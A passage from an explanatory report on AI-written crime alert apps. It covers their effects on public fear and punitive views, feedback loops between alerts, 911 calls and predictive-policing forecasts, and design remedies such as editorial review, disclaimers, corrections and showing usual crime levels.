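Experiments also suggest that the suspect's identity affects punitive attitudes. In *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar (2000) showed people in Los Angeles a local television newscast containing a crime story and varied whether the suspect was Black or White. Seeing a Black suspect increased White viewers' support for punitive policies, but not Black viewers'. The researchers measured attitudes soon after the broadcast, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

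Residents' posts and doorbell videos often describe or show a suspect, while a text alert may report only "shots fired." The political effect of alerts might therefore depend more on what they reveal about suspects than on the number of alerts people receive.

National opinion on punishment doesn't follow perceived crime closely. Support for the death penalty fell to 49 percent in 2026, its first reading below half since 1971, as Jones (2026) reports in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*. It had peaked at 80 percent in 1994. Record concern about crime in 2023 did not reverse the decline, which Gallup's *Crime* attributes largely to lower support among younger generations. Campaigners quoted by Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, point to recent failed executions. However, the drop from the previous year was only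 three points in a poll of 1,200 people, so it may be sampling error.

### What happens when people learn the crime rate

If false beliefs about crime lead to tougher views, correcting those beliefs should soften the views. *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* (Esberg and Mummolo, 2018) found that Americans readily changed their beliefs when shown accurate statistics, but the same statistics had less effect inside a typical news article about a crime.

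The effect of correcting people's beliefs about crime also fades. Larsen and Olsen (2020), in *Reducing Bias in Citizens' Perception of Crime Rates*, mailed Danes the true burglary figures and surveyed them over time. Recipients' beliefs were still more accurate several weeks later, but their earlier pessimism eventually returned.

Evidence is mixed on whether political views change when beliefs about crime do. In a survey experiment in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Gilens told some Americans that crime had fallen, and they became less supportive of prison spending. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people a fact-check of Donald Trump's claims about crime in his convention speech during the 2016 campaign. Beliefs about crime became more accurate, even among his supporters, but opinions of Trump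 did not measurably change.

Both results make sense because whether to build more prisons depends quite directly on how much crime there is, while people like or dislike a candidate for many reasons. So if alerts do raise perceived crime, they might affect a ballot measure on police funding more than the choice of a mayor. Even this is uncertain, because the experiments used statistics to lower people's estimates, while alerts give examples that may raise them, and the two effects need not be equal and opposite.

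### What may carry over to alerts

Alerts, like the Italian news programs, supply a steady stream of crime stories without showing how common crime is, but the differences are considerable. An Italian viewer might watch half an hour of news every evening for years and have few other sources, while an alert takes seconds to read. The Swiss newspapers covered killings during a heated campaign, and most alerts have no obvious connection to anything on the ballot. The Italian and Swiss designs come close to random assignment, but that doesn't mean their estimates apply to another medium.

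One reason alerts might have a stronger effect than television is that they concern places readers use. User comments can also add a political message that the alert lacks, as when Citizen users blamed a Brooklyn shooting on cuts to police overtime. A study would have to separate the effect of the alert from that of the comments, which may come from people with strong political views that they would hold without the alerts.

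A 2023 survey by Hopp, Ferrucci and Reeves, the closest to a direct study of apps and politics, found that Nextdoor users were more supportive of aggressive policing. It concerned residents' posts rather than automated alerts and did not measure votes. Self-selection is also a problem, because people who already worry about crime or want tougher policing may be more likely to join.

Citizen launched in different cities at different times, so researchers could avoid this problem by comparing local election results before and after the app arrived with results in similar cities that did not yet have it, much as Mastrorocco and Minale did with Italian regions. They would have to check that the company hadn't chosen cities where crime was already becoming a political issue. CrimeRadar is less suitable for this comparison because it covers every state.

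Alerts could also influence policy without changing any user's vote. In *Is the Next Misinformation Crisis Fear-Based and Local?* (2022), Vo describes how doorbell footage reaches local television and how viral clips of petty theft outrage residents and politicians. Vo had been reporting on state laws that made stealing packages from porches a felony. She mentions the argument that neighborhood platforms are replacing local newspapers and reshaping local politics, but does not test it. A legislator who sees the same clip on the evening news and in angry emails may conclude that voters want a new law, even if most voters have never opened the app.

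## How alerts feed into data used by later systems

Alerts can affect people who never see them by changing the data that other software uses. An alert might prompt calls to the police, and those calls might enter the records used to forecast where patrols are needed. Or someone might repost the alert online, where another alert system, a search tool or a chatbot might retrieve it. Either could create a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data that it or another system later learns from.

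Nobody has traced an alert all the way along either route, but there is good evidence for some of the links.

| Route | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Police data | A false alert prompts calls to the police | Documented in Boulder, without a count |
| Police data | Dispatchers log those calls as reports of crime | Hypothesis |
| Police data | Call records influence a patrol forecast | Documented in Pittsburgh |
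| Police data | Patrols add to the records behind the next forecast | Simulations |
| Online text | People repost alerts | Documented in several places |
| Online text | An alert system uses an online post | Documented in Boulder |
| Online text | An alert system repeats another system's alert | Hypothesis |
| Online text | Alerts change a chatbot's answers about a neighborhood | Hypothesis |

The studies of patrol forecasts involved no crime alerts. Most of the reposting cases concern AI-written ones.

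### From an alert to a patrol forecast

Boulder's dispatchers took several calls after Nextdoor's false alert about an active shooter. WPXI reported that police in Delmont told anyone who received one of the fictitious Life360 alerts, or had questions, to call the department.

Calls about something online can also lead police to send more officers without a forecast. In August 2026, several parents in Springdale, Pennsylvania, called the borough police about a post in which a student threatened to "shoot up" a school. The school district's police judged the threat unfounded, but police still planned to increase their presence there, according to WPXI's *Police to increase presence at Allegheny Valley Junior-Senior High School* (2026). The parents were responding to a student's post rather than an automated alert, and extra officers at a school for a few days won't necessarily affect later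 forecasts.

A call can affect a forecast only if it is recorded as a sign of crime. If a resident calls to ask whether there is a shooter downtown, the dispatcher might log the call as a request for information, log it as a report of a shooter, or not log it at all. Nobody appears to have checked which is most common, and this is the least certain step between an alert and a forecast. Researchers could search dispatchers' notes for the names of alert apps and see how dispatchers classified those calls.

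The evidence that call records can influence patrols is firmer. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a year-long trial in Pittsburgh that began in November 2017. The researchers divided the city into 500-foot squares and chose 36 for extra patrols each week. Half were chronic hot spots, the squares with the most serious violent crime over the previous 12 months. The others were temporary hot spots, where a neural network predicted that violence would rise above the square's usual level. The network was trained on earlier crimes and counts of several types of 911 call.

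Fitzpatrick and colleagues split each of the city's six police zones in half, randomly chose which half got patrols first, and then alternated every week. Hot spots that got patrols had 25.3 percent fewer serious violent crimes than those that didn't, a difference of 24 crimes. Officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each. They had instructions to talk with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, so the trial doesn't show what a harsher program would do.

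A burst of calls about a false alert could have sent one of these patrols to the wrong square. However, the network was trained to predict recorded violent crime rather than calls. If many people called because of false alerts, their calls would predict violence less well, and retraining could reduce the weight the network gave to calls. That might take a while, because the network was trained on two years of data at a time. A simpler system that counted every call as a crime would never make this adjustment.

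Pittsburgh's trial ended well before the AI scanner apps appeared. It shows that a police department has used 911 calls in this way, but not how many departments do so now.

### How patrols shape the records behind a forecast

Police record incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. Residents can report a crime wherever the police are, but officers can discover crimes only where they go. If a forecast sends officers to one area, they will find crimes there, and the records of those crimes may lead the next forecast to send them back.

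*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem with an urn model. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same color. The balls in the urn therefore serve as both the record of past crime and the forecast.

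Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The urn can still settle on almost any mix of red and black, not just an even one. The early draws matter most, because adding a ball changes the mix more when there are few in the urn. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely, so collecting more data does not lead the software to the correct even split.

If one area has even slightly more crime, the result is more extreme. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11 percent chance in B, the share of patrols going to B will eventually approach 100 percent. Each visit to B is more likely to add a ball, and each new ball makes another visit more likely. A's crimes stay out of the data because officers rarely go there.

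Reports from residents weaken this effect because they keep arriving from both areas. Ensign and colleagues' equation 3, in a slightly rearranged form, gives the long-run share of patrols that go to A when the forecast uses both kinds of incident:

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa-\sqrt{(1+\kappa)^2-4\kappa\lambda^*}}{2}$$

with

$$\lambda^* = \frac{r_A}{r_A+r_B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r(r_A+r_B)}{w_d(d_B-d_A)}$$

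The symbols mean:

- *x*\* is A's share of patrols, so B's share is 1 − *x*\*.
- *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the rates at which residents report incidents in each area.
- *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the rates at which a visiting officer discovers them.
- *w*<sub>r</sub> and *w*<sub>d</sub> are the weights that the forecast gives to reported and discovered incidents. They add up to 1.
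- *λ*\* is A's share of all reported incidents. A would get this share of patrols if the forecast used reports alone.
- *κ* compares the total weight of reports with the weighted gap between the areas in discovered incidents. The larger it is, the closer *x*\* is to *λ*\*.

The formula for *κ* divides by the gap in discoveries, so it is undefined when the gap is zero. In that case, A's share of patrols is *λ*\*.

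Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two neighborhoods with the most past incidents on record, where the estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The neighborhood with more drug use should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. When the model used only discovered incidents, that neighborhood ended up with all of the patrols. When discovered and reported incidents had equal weight, the error was much smaller but didn't disappear. Equation 3 puts the neighborhood's share in that case at about 60 percent.

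### A worked example with alerts

Return to areas A and B, with true crime rates of 0.10 and 0.11. Residents report crimes and officers discover them at exactly those rates, and the forecast gives the two kinds of incident equal weight. B has 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or 52.4 percent, of the crime. The equation gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21}{0.5 \times 0.01} = 21, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{0.10}{0.21} \approx 0.476, \qquad x^* = \frac{22-\sqrt{484-40}}{2} \approx 0.464$$

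B therefore gets 53.6 percent of patrols, slightly more than its share of crime. Reports prevent the runaway result, but they would help less if the forecast relied mainly on incidents discovered by officers. If those incidents had 90 percent of the weight, B would get 62.4 percent of patrols.

Now suppose alerts lead residents of B to make 20 percent more reports while crime stays the same. B's report rate rises from 0.11 to 0.132, which makes *κ* 23.2 and *λ*\* about 0.431. B's share of patrols rises to 57.9 percent.

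The 20 percent is an assumption, since no study has measured how much alerts raise reporting. The result also holds only if the unfounded calls stay in the data. The table shows the result under different assumptions about reporting.

| Effect of alerts on reports | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| No effect | 53.6% |
| 20% more reports in B | 57.9% |
| 20% more reports in both areas | 53.4% |
| 20% fewer reports in B | 48.1% |

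Alerts distort this forecast only when they change reporting more in one area than in the other. An equal increase in both areas makes the forecast slightly more accurate, because reports then count for more relative to what officers discover. The last row matters too, because residents may call less when they think the police already know, as may have happened after St. Louis installed gunshot sensors. B would then get less than half the patrols even though it has more crime.

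In this example, most of the error in the 57.9 percent figure comes from the extra, inaccurate reports. If the forecast left out incidents discovered by patrols, there would be no feedback, but B would still get 56.9 percent of patrols. Feedback adds only about one percentage point.

The loop might be stronger if extra patrols also produced extra alerts. Officers talk on the radio when they make a stop, and a scanner app might turn some of that talk into alerts, which could prompt more calls from the same area. The urn model doesn't include this step, and nobody has measured it.

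### Unequal reporting and the Baltimore simulation

Crime reports can mislead a forecast even when no alerts are involved. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study in which Akpinar and colleagues simulated crimes in Bogotá, Colombia. They set the number of crimes in each district to match its victimization rate, then removed some according to how often victims there went to the police. Two forecasting methods both predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less, whatever the true level of crime.

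If two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the records will make the first look twice as dangerous. Alerts could widen that gap by prompting more calls from the first district, or narrow it by encouraging victims in the second to come forward. More reports therefore don't necessarily distort the records, and researchers would need to know how many of the new reports concerned real crimes.

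Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Brantingham added records to real crime data, or removed them, to imitate officers exaggerating or playing down offenses. Adding 10 percent more crimes noticeably changed the model's estimates of how crime behaves. A larger share of records had to be removed to have a similar effect. This suggests that a forecast may be more sensitive to false reports than to missing ones, but a change in the estimates does not necessarily move many patrols.

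Semsar and colleagues ran their own simulation, which was more realistic than the two-area urn. They used crime records from Baltimore and simulated sending either 40 or 400 officers around the city each day for 300 days, starting in January 2019. One officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood, two officers had a 75 percent chance, and so on. In half of the settings, the forecast also used reports from residents, who had a 40 percent chance of reporting each crime.

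The researchers tested PredPol, a commercial forecasting method that assumes each crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. They compared it with two simpler maps of past crime, one using a month of records and the other at least a year. They ran all three methods in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the use of residents' reports and the types of crime.

How often bias grew depended on the method and the measure. Patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, six with the one-month map, and three with the longer one. The gap between Black and White neighborhoods in their average share of police grew in only four settings with PredPol and two with each map. PredPol's bias tended to grow faster, but it was still the fairest and most accurate method on average in most settings.

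The direction of the bias depended on the crime data used to train PredPol. Patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most settings when it was trained on all crimes. So a feedback loop may not always send more police to the neighborhoods that critics of the software worry about most.

Some of the improvements may have been temporary. If patrols start out concentrated in Black neighborhoods and keep shifting toward White ones, the gap will shrink to zero and then grow in the other direction. A simulation that stops at day 300 might show only the shrinking. Real crime patterns also changed during the year, while the urn model's crime rates are fixed.

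The Baltimore simulation used the same 40 percent reporting rate everywhere, so it can't show what happens when alerts raise reporting in some neighborhoods and not others. The researchers have put their code online, so testing this would take fairly little work. They could raise the rate in neighborhoods with many alerts, add some unfounded reports, and see how far the patrols moved.

### Breaking the loop

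An analyst can correct incidents reported by the public and incidents discovered by police separately. Removing unfounded calls keeps the extra reports prompted by alerts out of the forecast, and reweighting discovered incidents corrects for where officers patrolled.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose officers spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and discover one crime a day in each. The raw record contains 90 crimes from A and 10 from B. If the software discards 90 percent of A's incidents and 10 percent of B's, it keeps 9 from each, which correctly reflects their equal daily rates. Weighting each incident in inverse proportion to the patrols in its area has a similar effect without discarding any.

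When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data in this way before giving it to PredPol, the forecasts were still noisy, but they moved around the correct split instead of drifting away from it. A police department could use this method without changing the forecasting software or even knowing how it works.

Reweighting discovered incidents does not correct for the extra reports that alerts produce. The next table shows areas A and B again, with 20 percent more reports in B and the weighting version of the correction applied.

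| Correction | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Reweight discovered incidents | 54.8% |
| Remove the unfounded calls | 53.6% |
| Both | 52.4% |

Only the combination makes B's share of patrols equal its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues likewise warn that their solutions may fail if reports don't follow the true crime rate.

Removing unfounded calls is harder in practice than it looks in the table. Pittsburgh's call records described how each call ended, which analysts could use as a filter. But a call that police didn't confirm may still have been about a real crime. In Chicago, a rule requiring physical evidence would have removed about nine out of ten gunshot-sensor alerts, probably including some real shootings.

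Using only confirmed calls in the forecast could create a new feedback loop. Officers are more likely to find a suspect or a shell casing if they arrive quickly, and they may arrive sooner where patrols are already concentrated. The forecast would then keep a larger share of calls from those areas, so data on reported incidents would depend partly on where police patrol, as data on discovered incidents does. It would be safer to remove only calls that police had established were false, such as those about Boulder's nonexistent shooter, and keep the uncertain ones.

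### From a repost to another alert

Along the other route, alerts spread as text and pictures rather than as calls, like the screenshots of the false Boulder and Frederick alerts. People can add errors when they repost. In Butler County, Pennsylvania, a woman who had received an active shooter alert warned others on Facebook about a shooter near an interstate exit but gave the wrong location, according to the Butler Eagle's *Online threats taken seriously by emergency services and police*. The county's emergency services director told the paper that people have called 911 about things they saw online that turned out to be untrue. An inaccurate repost can therefore enter police data through a 911 call.

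A copy of an alert may lack information that the original had. Firehouse reported that CrimeRadar's disclaimer appears when a user opens an alert to see the details, so a screenshot of the notification alone would omit it. Copies can also outlast the original. CrimeRadar's false report of an apartment fire in Longmont later disappeared from the app, but deleting an alert doesn't delete screenshots of it. Software that searches the web afterward may find only the copy.

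Some alert systems use online posts. Boulder's false alert came from an old post, although the police account doesn't suggest that the post was itself a copy of an alert. Samdesk, the company behind Nextdoor's AI alerts, also takes information from Nextdoor. It announced that its AI would use public agencies' posts on Nextdoor to produce alerts for its clients. In another announcement, Samdesk (2025) said that its safety alerts would appear in Nextdoor's feed, which it described as reaching 100 million neighbors.

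So information can go from Nextdoor to Samdesk and back. But the announcement covers only public agencies' posts, so a resident who reposts a false alert on Nextdoor shouldn't be able to start a loop this way. A police department might start one by accident. If it posted on Nextdoor that there was no active shooter at the library, software that missed the word "no" could turn the denial into a new alert. There is no known case of this, and Samdesk may well have safeguards against it.

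Copying is particularly harmful when software treats several posts as independent confirmation. Suppose the chance of a shooting at a particular school on a given afternoon is 1 in 1,000 before anyone says anything, and a report of one is 100 times as likely if it is happening as if it isn't. After one report, the chance is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 100}{0.001 \times 100 + 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a second, independent report would raise the chance that the shooting was real to about 91 percent. If the second report only copies the first, the chance should stay at 9 percent. A system that counted the copy as a new witness would wrongly rate the shooting as almost certainly real instead of probably false. People reading their own feeds can make the same mistake.

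### The school threat that CrimeRadar reportedly repeated

The known case that comes closest to an alert system repeating a false online report occurred in Stark County, Ohio, in 2026. According to *Crime Radar Pulse*, an AI-generated report of a school threat spread on social media, and CrimeRadar then alerted users to a possible device at Middlebranch. Another page from the same automated digest, *CrimeRadar false alert incidents* (2026), also describes the threat as false and AI-generated.

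Neither page explains how the threat reached CrimeRadar. The company describes its source as dispatch radio, so it seems more likely that the app summarized radio traffic than that it picked up the social media post directly. Somebody probably saw the post and called the police, and a dispatcher sent officers to check. If so, an online falsehood led to an alert that people could post online again.

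In that case, CrimeRadar's software may have worked as intended, and a better speech model would not have stopped it from repeating the hoax.

The digest is weak evidence even for the basic facts. It was inconsistent about whether the Park Rapids man had sued CrimeRadar, and it described license plate cameras as a source for apps like CrimeRadar, which doesn't match the company's own account of its data. The Stark County case should therefore count only as a reported example until police or a local reporter confirm what happened. The digest's mistakes are perhaps better evidence for the wider concern, since they show that people who find an automated summary through a search can get unreliable information about alerts.

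### Crime forecasts and chatbots that use online text

Reposted alerts could also enter crime forecasts directly. Semsar and colleagues describe research by Vivek and Prathap, who found that the number of crime-related tweets matched real crime counts fairly well and suggested using tweets as a substitute for crime data in some categories. Tam and colleagues combined the emotional tone of tweets with past crime records, and their model was about 97 percent accurate at identifying tweets that could indicate a crime.

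That figure measures how well software can sort tweets, not how often the crimes happened. The software could correctly sort a tweet repeating a false gunfire alert as a tweet about crime. If people in one neighborhood reposted every alert and people in another rarely did, a forecast based on tweets would tend to overstate the difference in crime between the two neighborhoods. These are research models, and there is no evidence that a police department has sent patrols to the wrong place because of reposted alerts.

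A chatbot could pick up an alert from reposts in its training data or by searching the web to answer a question. One false alert would hardly change its answers about Chicago, because people have written millions of pages about the city. It might have more effect on answers about a town of 3,000 people where the alert and the arguments about it make up much of what the web contains on local crime.

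Even a correction of a false alert can distort the data that later systems use. CrimeRadar reported shots fired at an elementary school in Streetsboro, Ohio, after its software turned "fire alarm" into "firearm," according to News 5 Cleveland's *CrimeRadar admits report of shots fired at Streetsboro elementary school was serious*. The article makes clear that there was no shooting, but it necessarily repeats the town's name beside "shots fired." A chatbot that read the whole article should understand that no shooting occurred, but a simpler tool that counted how often a place appeared with words about gun crime would treat the correction as another report of gun crime.

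No published test appears to show whether crime alerts change what language models say about a neighborhood's safety, so claims that alerts have led chatbots to describe certain neighborhoods as dangerous are speculation. A model might give too much weight to a list of frightening incidents, as people often do, or it might do better than people by looking up the number of crimes and dividing by the population.

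Researchers could easily test whether alerts distort a model's estimates of risk. They could give the model the population and crime rate of an invented neighborhood and ask for a resident's chance of becoming a victim in the next year. They could then add 20 accurate alerts about crimes already counted in that rate and ask again. The answer shouldn't change. They could also vary only the neighborhood's racial makeup to check whether the same alerts had a larger effect when most residents were Black. Finally, they could repeat the test with web search turned on, using real towns that had received false alerts, to see whether the model found the alerts, the corrections or neither.

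## What corrections and design changes can do

App companies can try to stop false alerts, correct them afterward, or help users judge their risk when alerts are accurate. CrimeRadar and Nextdoor have mostly worked on false alerts, but no public data show how many errors their safeguards catch. The main study of less frightening designs covered safety posts and alerts in general, not AI-written ones, and the research on false alarms concerns weather warnings.

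### Review before sending

Checking alerts before they go out can stop reports of events that never happened, but it can't correct the slanted picture created by a feed of accurate, alarming reports. CrimeRadar refers particularly sensitive cases to a person. Nextdoor adds human oversight "as needed," and has introduced extra checks for alerts about events such as mass shootings and wildfires, according to Firehouse.

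Reviewing every alert would require a large staff. CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports in one day around Longmont, a city of roughly 100,000 people. An editor who spent a minute on each would need an hour. At the same rate per resident, reviewing alerts for the whole country would take about 3,400 hours a day, or 425 people working eight-hour shifts.

Reviewing only the most serious alerts takes much less time. In the earlier invented example, software produced 95 true shooting alerts and 200 false ones from 100,000 transmissions. Checking all 295 would take about five hours. If the editors caught 160 of the false alerts and wrongly blocked 5 of the true ones, users would receive 90 true alerts and 40 false ones. The share of alerts that were true would rise from 32 to 69 percent.

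Editorial review only works if serious alerts reach an editor. CrimeRadar's criteria missed the false report from Orange Town Hall, but a rule that held back any summary containing the word "shooter" would have caught it.

The main drawback of checking alerts before sending them is delay. A minute hardly matters for a car break-in that is already over, but it could matter a great deal if someone is still shooting. False reports of a shooting also cause the most alarm, so the alerts that most need checking are the ones users need most quickly. A company could compromise by sending the first notice immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and promising an update within minutes.

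### Disclaimers

A disclaimer addresses misplaced confidence in an alert without delaying its release. CrimeRadar's reads, "Not official report. AI-generated from public dispatch audio. Verify with official sources." Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Firehouse that strong disclaimers are important because people often think machines are more accurate than humans.

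CrimeRadar's notice is weak because users see it only after opening the alert, and because it is the same on every alert, so it can't help them tell accurate alerts from inaccurate ones. The app put the same notice on an accurate report of a grass fire near Longmont and on a report of an apartment fire that the city knew nothing about.

CrimeRadar also lets users play the original radio message, which is more useful because they can check the alert against it. Someone who listened to the recording from Bend could have made out "Shop with a Cop." But the audio linked to the apartment fire contained no location, so a listener could have noticed that the location was missing but not learned whether there was a fire.

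### Deleting a false alert and correcting it

Users can tell CrimeRadar that a summary is inaccurate or that the incident isn't real. If enough of them do, the app removes the report automatically, and a review follows to improve the audio processing, according to the Athol Daily News. The company also updates or removes a report when a public agency points out a discrepancy.

Automatic removal is fast and cheap, but it relies on complaints from people who know what happened. A false alert about a fire in an occupied office building will attract complaints within minutes, while one about a shooting on an empty street at 3 a.m. may attract none. A low removal threshold would help in quiet places, but it would also let a few mistaken or malicious users delete a true alert.

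Deleting a false alert protects people who have not yet seen it. Suppose a false report of a shooting goes out at 9:00, 5,000 people read it by 9:20, and the app then deletes it. Another 1,000 people who would have opened the app later never see the report. The first 5,000 still believe there was a shooting. Most have no reason to look again, and those who do will find the alert gone, which could mean the report was false, police made an arrest, or the incident was too old to display.

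To reach those 5,000 people, the company would have to send a correction to the same phones. It should say what was wrong, for example, "There was no shooting at Town Hall. Our software misheard a name." The correction would interrupt people again and embarrass the company, and it still wouldn't reach everyone who saw a screenshot.

Police often issue the correction themselves. After CrimeRadar falsely reported a shooting in downtown Columbia, the department posted a warning on Facebook, which may have reached quite different people from those who received the alert. Nextdoor's arrangement is better in principle. The company said in a press release about its earthquake alerts that public agencies can view alerts on a map, answer residents' questions and link to official posts. But this leaves the police to check a private company's work, and Greenfield's police chief told the Athol Daily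 News that his department already has difficulty monitoring social media for false information.

### Five designs that worried users assessed

Once an alert is accurate, the remaining problem is how users interpret it. For their 2024 study, Chordia and colleagues interviewed 16 people who lived or worked in East Atlanta Village, a neighborhood of about 3,000 residents. All 16 used online platforms to follow local crime and had a dysfunctional fear of it. The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into five rough designs and showed them to 64 Americans who also had a dysfunctional fear of crime.

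Respondents predicted how each design would affect their concern about crime, from 1 ("decrease concern a lot") to 5 ("increase concern a lot"). They also predicted each design's effect on their quality of life, where higher scores meant an improvement. On both scales, 3 meant no effect.

| Design | Expected concern | Expected quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly official updates on closed cases | 2.33 | 3.82 |
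| Filter by distance, time and type of post | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Good news at the top of the feed | 2.52 | 3.65 |
| Ways to support local safety organizations | 2.77 | 3.31 |
| Map with incidents color-coded by threat | No significant change | 3.40 |

The map divided people most clearly. Forty-two percent expected it to raise their concern, and 30 percent expected less concern. Some wanted the map anyway because it would show them where not to go. One respondent expected it to harm their mental state, "but not so negatively to the point where I don't want the feature."

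These results are respondents' predictions from sketches of designs they had not used, and people can be poor judges of how a feature will make them feel after six months. The researchers recruited partly through private online groups, so the sample probably leaned toward urban, educated people who were comfortable with technology. They also asked respondents to imagine the features on Facebook or Nextdoor. Interviewees who used dedicated safety apps were less keen on good news, and some preferred to see incidents from a whole week or the entire city.

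The result for local organizations is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the same test statistics for that design as for the filter, although the averages and the spread of answers differ. Recalculating from the published figures gives a barely significant result (*p* ≈ 0.04), which is weak evidence given that the researchers were testing five designs.

### Updates, filters and usual crime levels

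Official updates had the largest expected benefit, and half of the interviewees had asked for news of how incidents ended. An update corrects the impression that every danger is ongoing. If Citizen had reported how the arson threat in Baltimore ended, users would not have seen a day-old threat still on the map. Providing updates mostly takes labor, since someone has to find out what happened and match it to the alert.

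Updates could also make the police seem more successful than they are, because the design in the study showed only closed cases. Including unsolved burglaries would be more accurate but might reassure people less. Some respondents said that even good results would reassure them only if crime fell.

Distance filters reduce the number of alerts about places that hardly affect the user. In the invented city from earlier, reducing the radius from one mile to half a mile would cut serious alerts from 440 a year to 110 and raise the number of days without one from 109 to about 270. Chordia and colleagues suggest that apps don't need to show incidents more than a mile away or more than 24 hours old.

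A narrow distance filter can hide useful alerts, such as one about a fire near a child's school. It may also make the remaining alerts more worrying, because they are all nearby. A quarter of respondents said the filter might cause them stress. The best default is probably a small radius around home, with the option to add other places and an exception for emergencies that could spread.

To judge whether 110 alerts is a lot, users also need to know the usual level of crime. In the invented city, a one-mile radius would contain an average of about 37 serious incidents a month, and most months would fall between 25 and 49 if only chance caused the variation. The app could add a line to each alert: "31 serious incidents within a mile this month, which is normal here. About 1 resident in 200 is a victim each year." This would help users avoid treating every alert as evidence of a crime wave.

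The comparison takes up little space but needs good data. The company would have to adjust the normal range whenever the app added a radio channel. Official crime figures avoid this problem but often arrive months late. The Atlanta interviewees objected to replacing individual posts with statistics, because they couldn't learn from a graph whom or what to look out for. Showing both seems sensible, though the Danish burglary experiment suggests the app would have to keep repeating the figures, since the effect of learning them faded.

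### When false alarms weaken the response to a true one

People may eventually ignore a source that is often wrong, even when it is right. The best evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths.

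Other studies have found little or no such effect. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false tornado warnings did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

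That last finding may help explain the disagreement, because a false alarm can reduce trust only if people find out that it was false. App companies therefore have an incentive to delete false alerts quietly instead of correcting them, since corrections show users how often the app is wrong. But quiet deletion leaves users believing in a crime that never happened.

If users do learn the error rate, ignoring alerts can be perfectly reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is true, *C* the cost of taking a precaution and *L* the harm that the precaution would prevent if the alert were true. Acting is worthwhile when

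$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose staying indoors for an hour is a loss of 1 unit, and avoiding a real shooting nearby is a gain of 10. People should then stay in if more than 10 percent of shooting alerts are true. In the invented city, 32 percent were true, so residents should stay in. In the safer town, only 5 percent were true, so a sensible resident would ignore all the alerts, including the real ones. The selective review described earlier would raise the town's figure to about 18 percent, making the alerts worth acting on.

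Telling people how likely an alert is to be true may also help. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing temperatures made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. An alert app could similarly state how often its shooting alerts had proved correct, if it first checked their accuracy.

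False alarms could erode trust in crime alerts faster than in weather warnings. People can usually see a storm when a tornado warning is issued, even if no tornado forms, but when a crime alert is wrong because a name was misheard on the radio, they see nothing that would explain the error. Weather warnings also come from a public agency with a long record. Nobody has tested whether false alerts from a private app would make people less responsive to official warnings on the same phone.

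### Whether fast alerts help people avoid danger

The companies mainly defend their alerts by saying that early information keeps people safe. According to CrimeRadar, users often say the app helps them avoid places where something is happening. Samdesk promises alerts "in seconds." When Nextdoor introduced its alerts, it argued that trusted information early in an emergency helps people make decisions about their family's safety.

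The argument is strongest for ongoing dangers that people can move away from, such as a fire, a gas leak or an active shooter. It is weaker for most robberies and break-ins, because the offender has usually gone by the time an alert arrives. Tornado research supports the idea that time to react matters. Simmons and Sutter found that the length of warning affected casualties about as much as false alarms did, which suggests that neither speed nor accuracy should be sacrificed entirely for the other.

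The evidence for the apps themselves is mostly anecdotal, like the Citizen investor's story about a friend who avoided a robbery. TownTalk's store listing for CrimeRadar shows a rating of 4.9 out of 5 from about 50,000 reviewers. The rating shows that many people like the app, but few of them can know whether it kept them from harm, and people who found it upsetting may have deleted it without leaving a review.

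A company could test the claim fairly easily by randomly delaying some non-urgent alerts by ten minutes. With users' consent, it could then use location data to see whether people who got the alerts promptly were more likely to turn away from the incident. This would measure avoidance rather than injuries prevented, which are probably too rare to count in a trial of any practical size.

### Who may be liable for an AI-written alert

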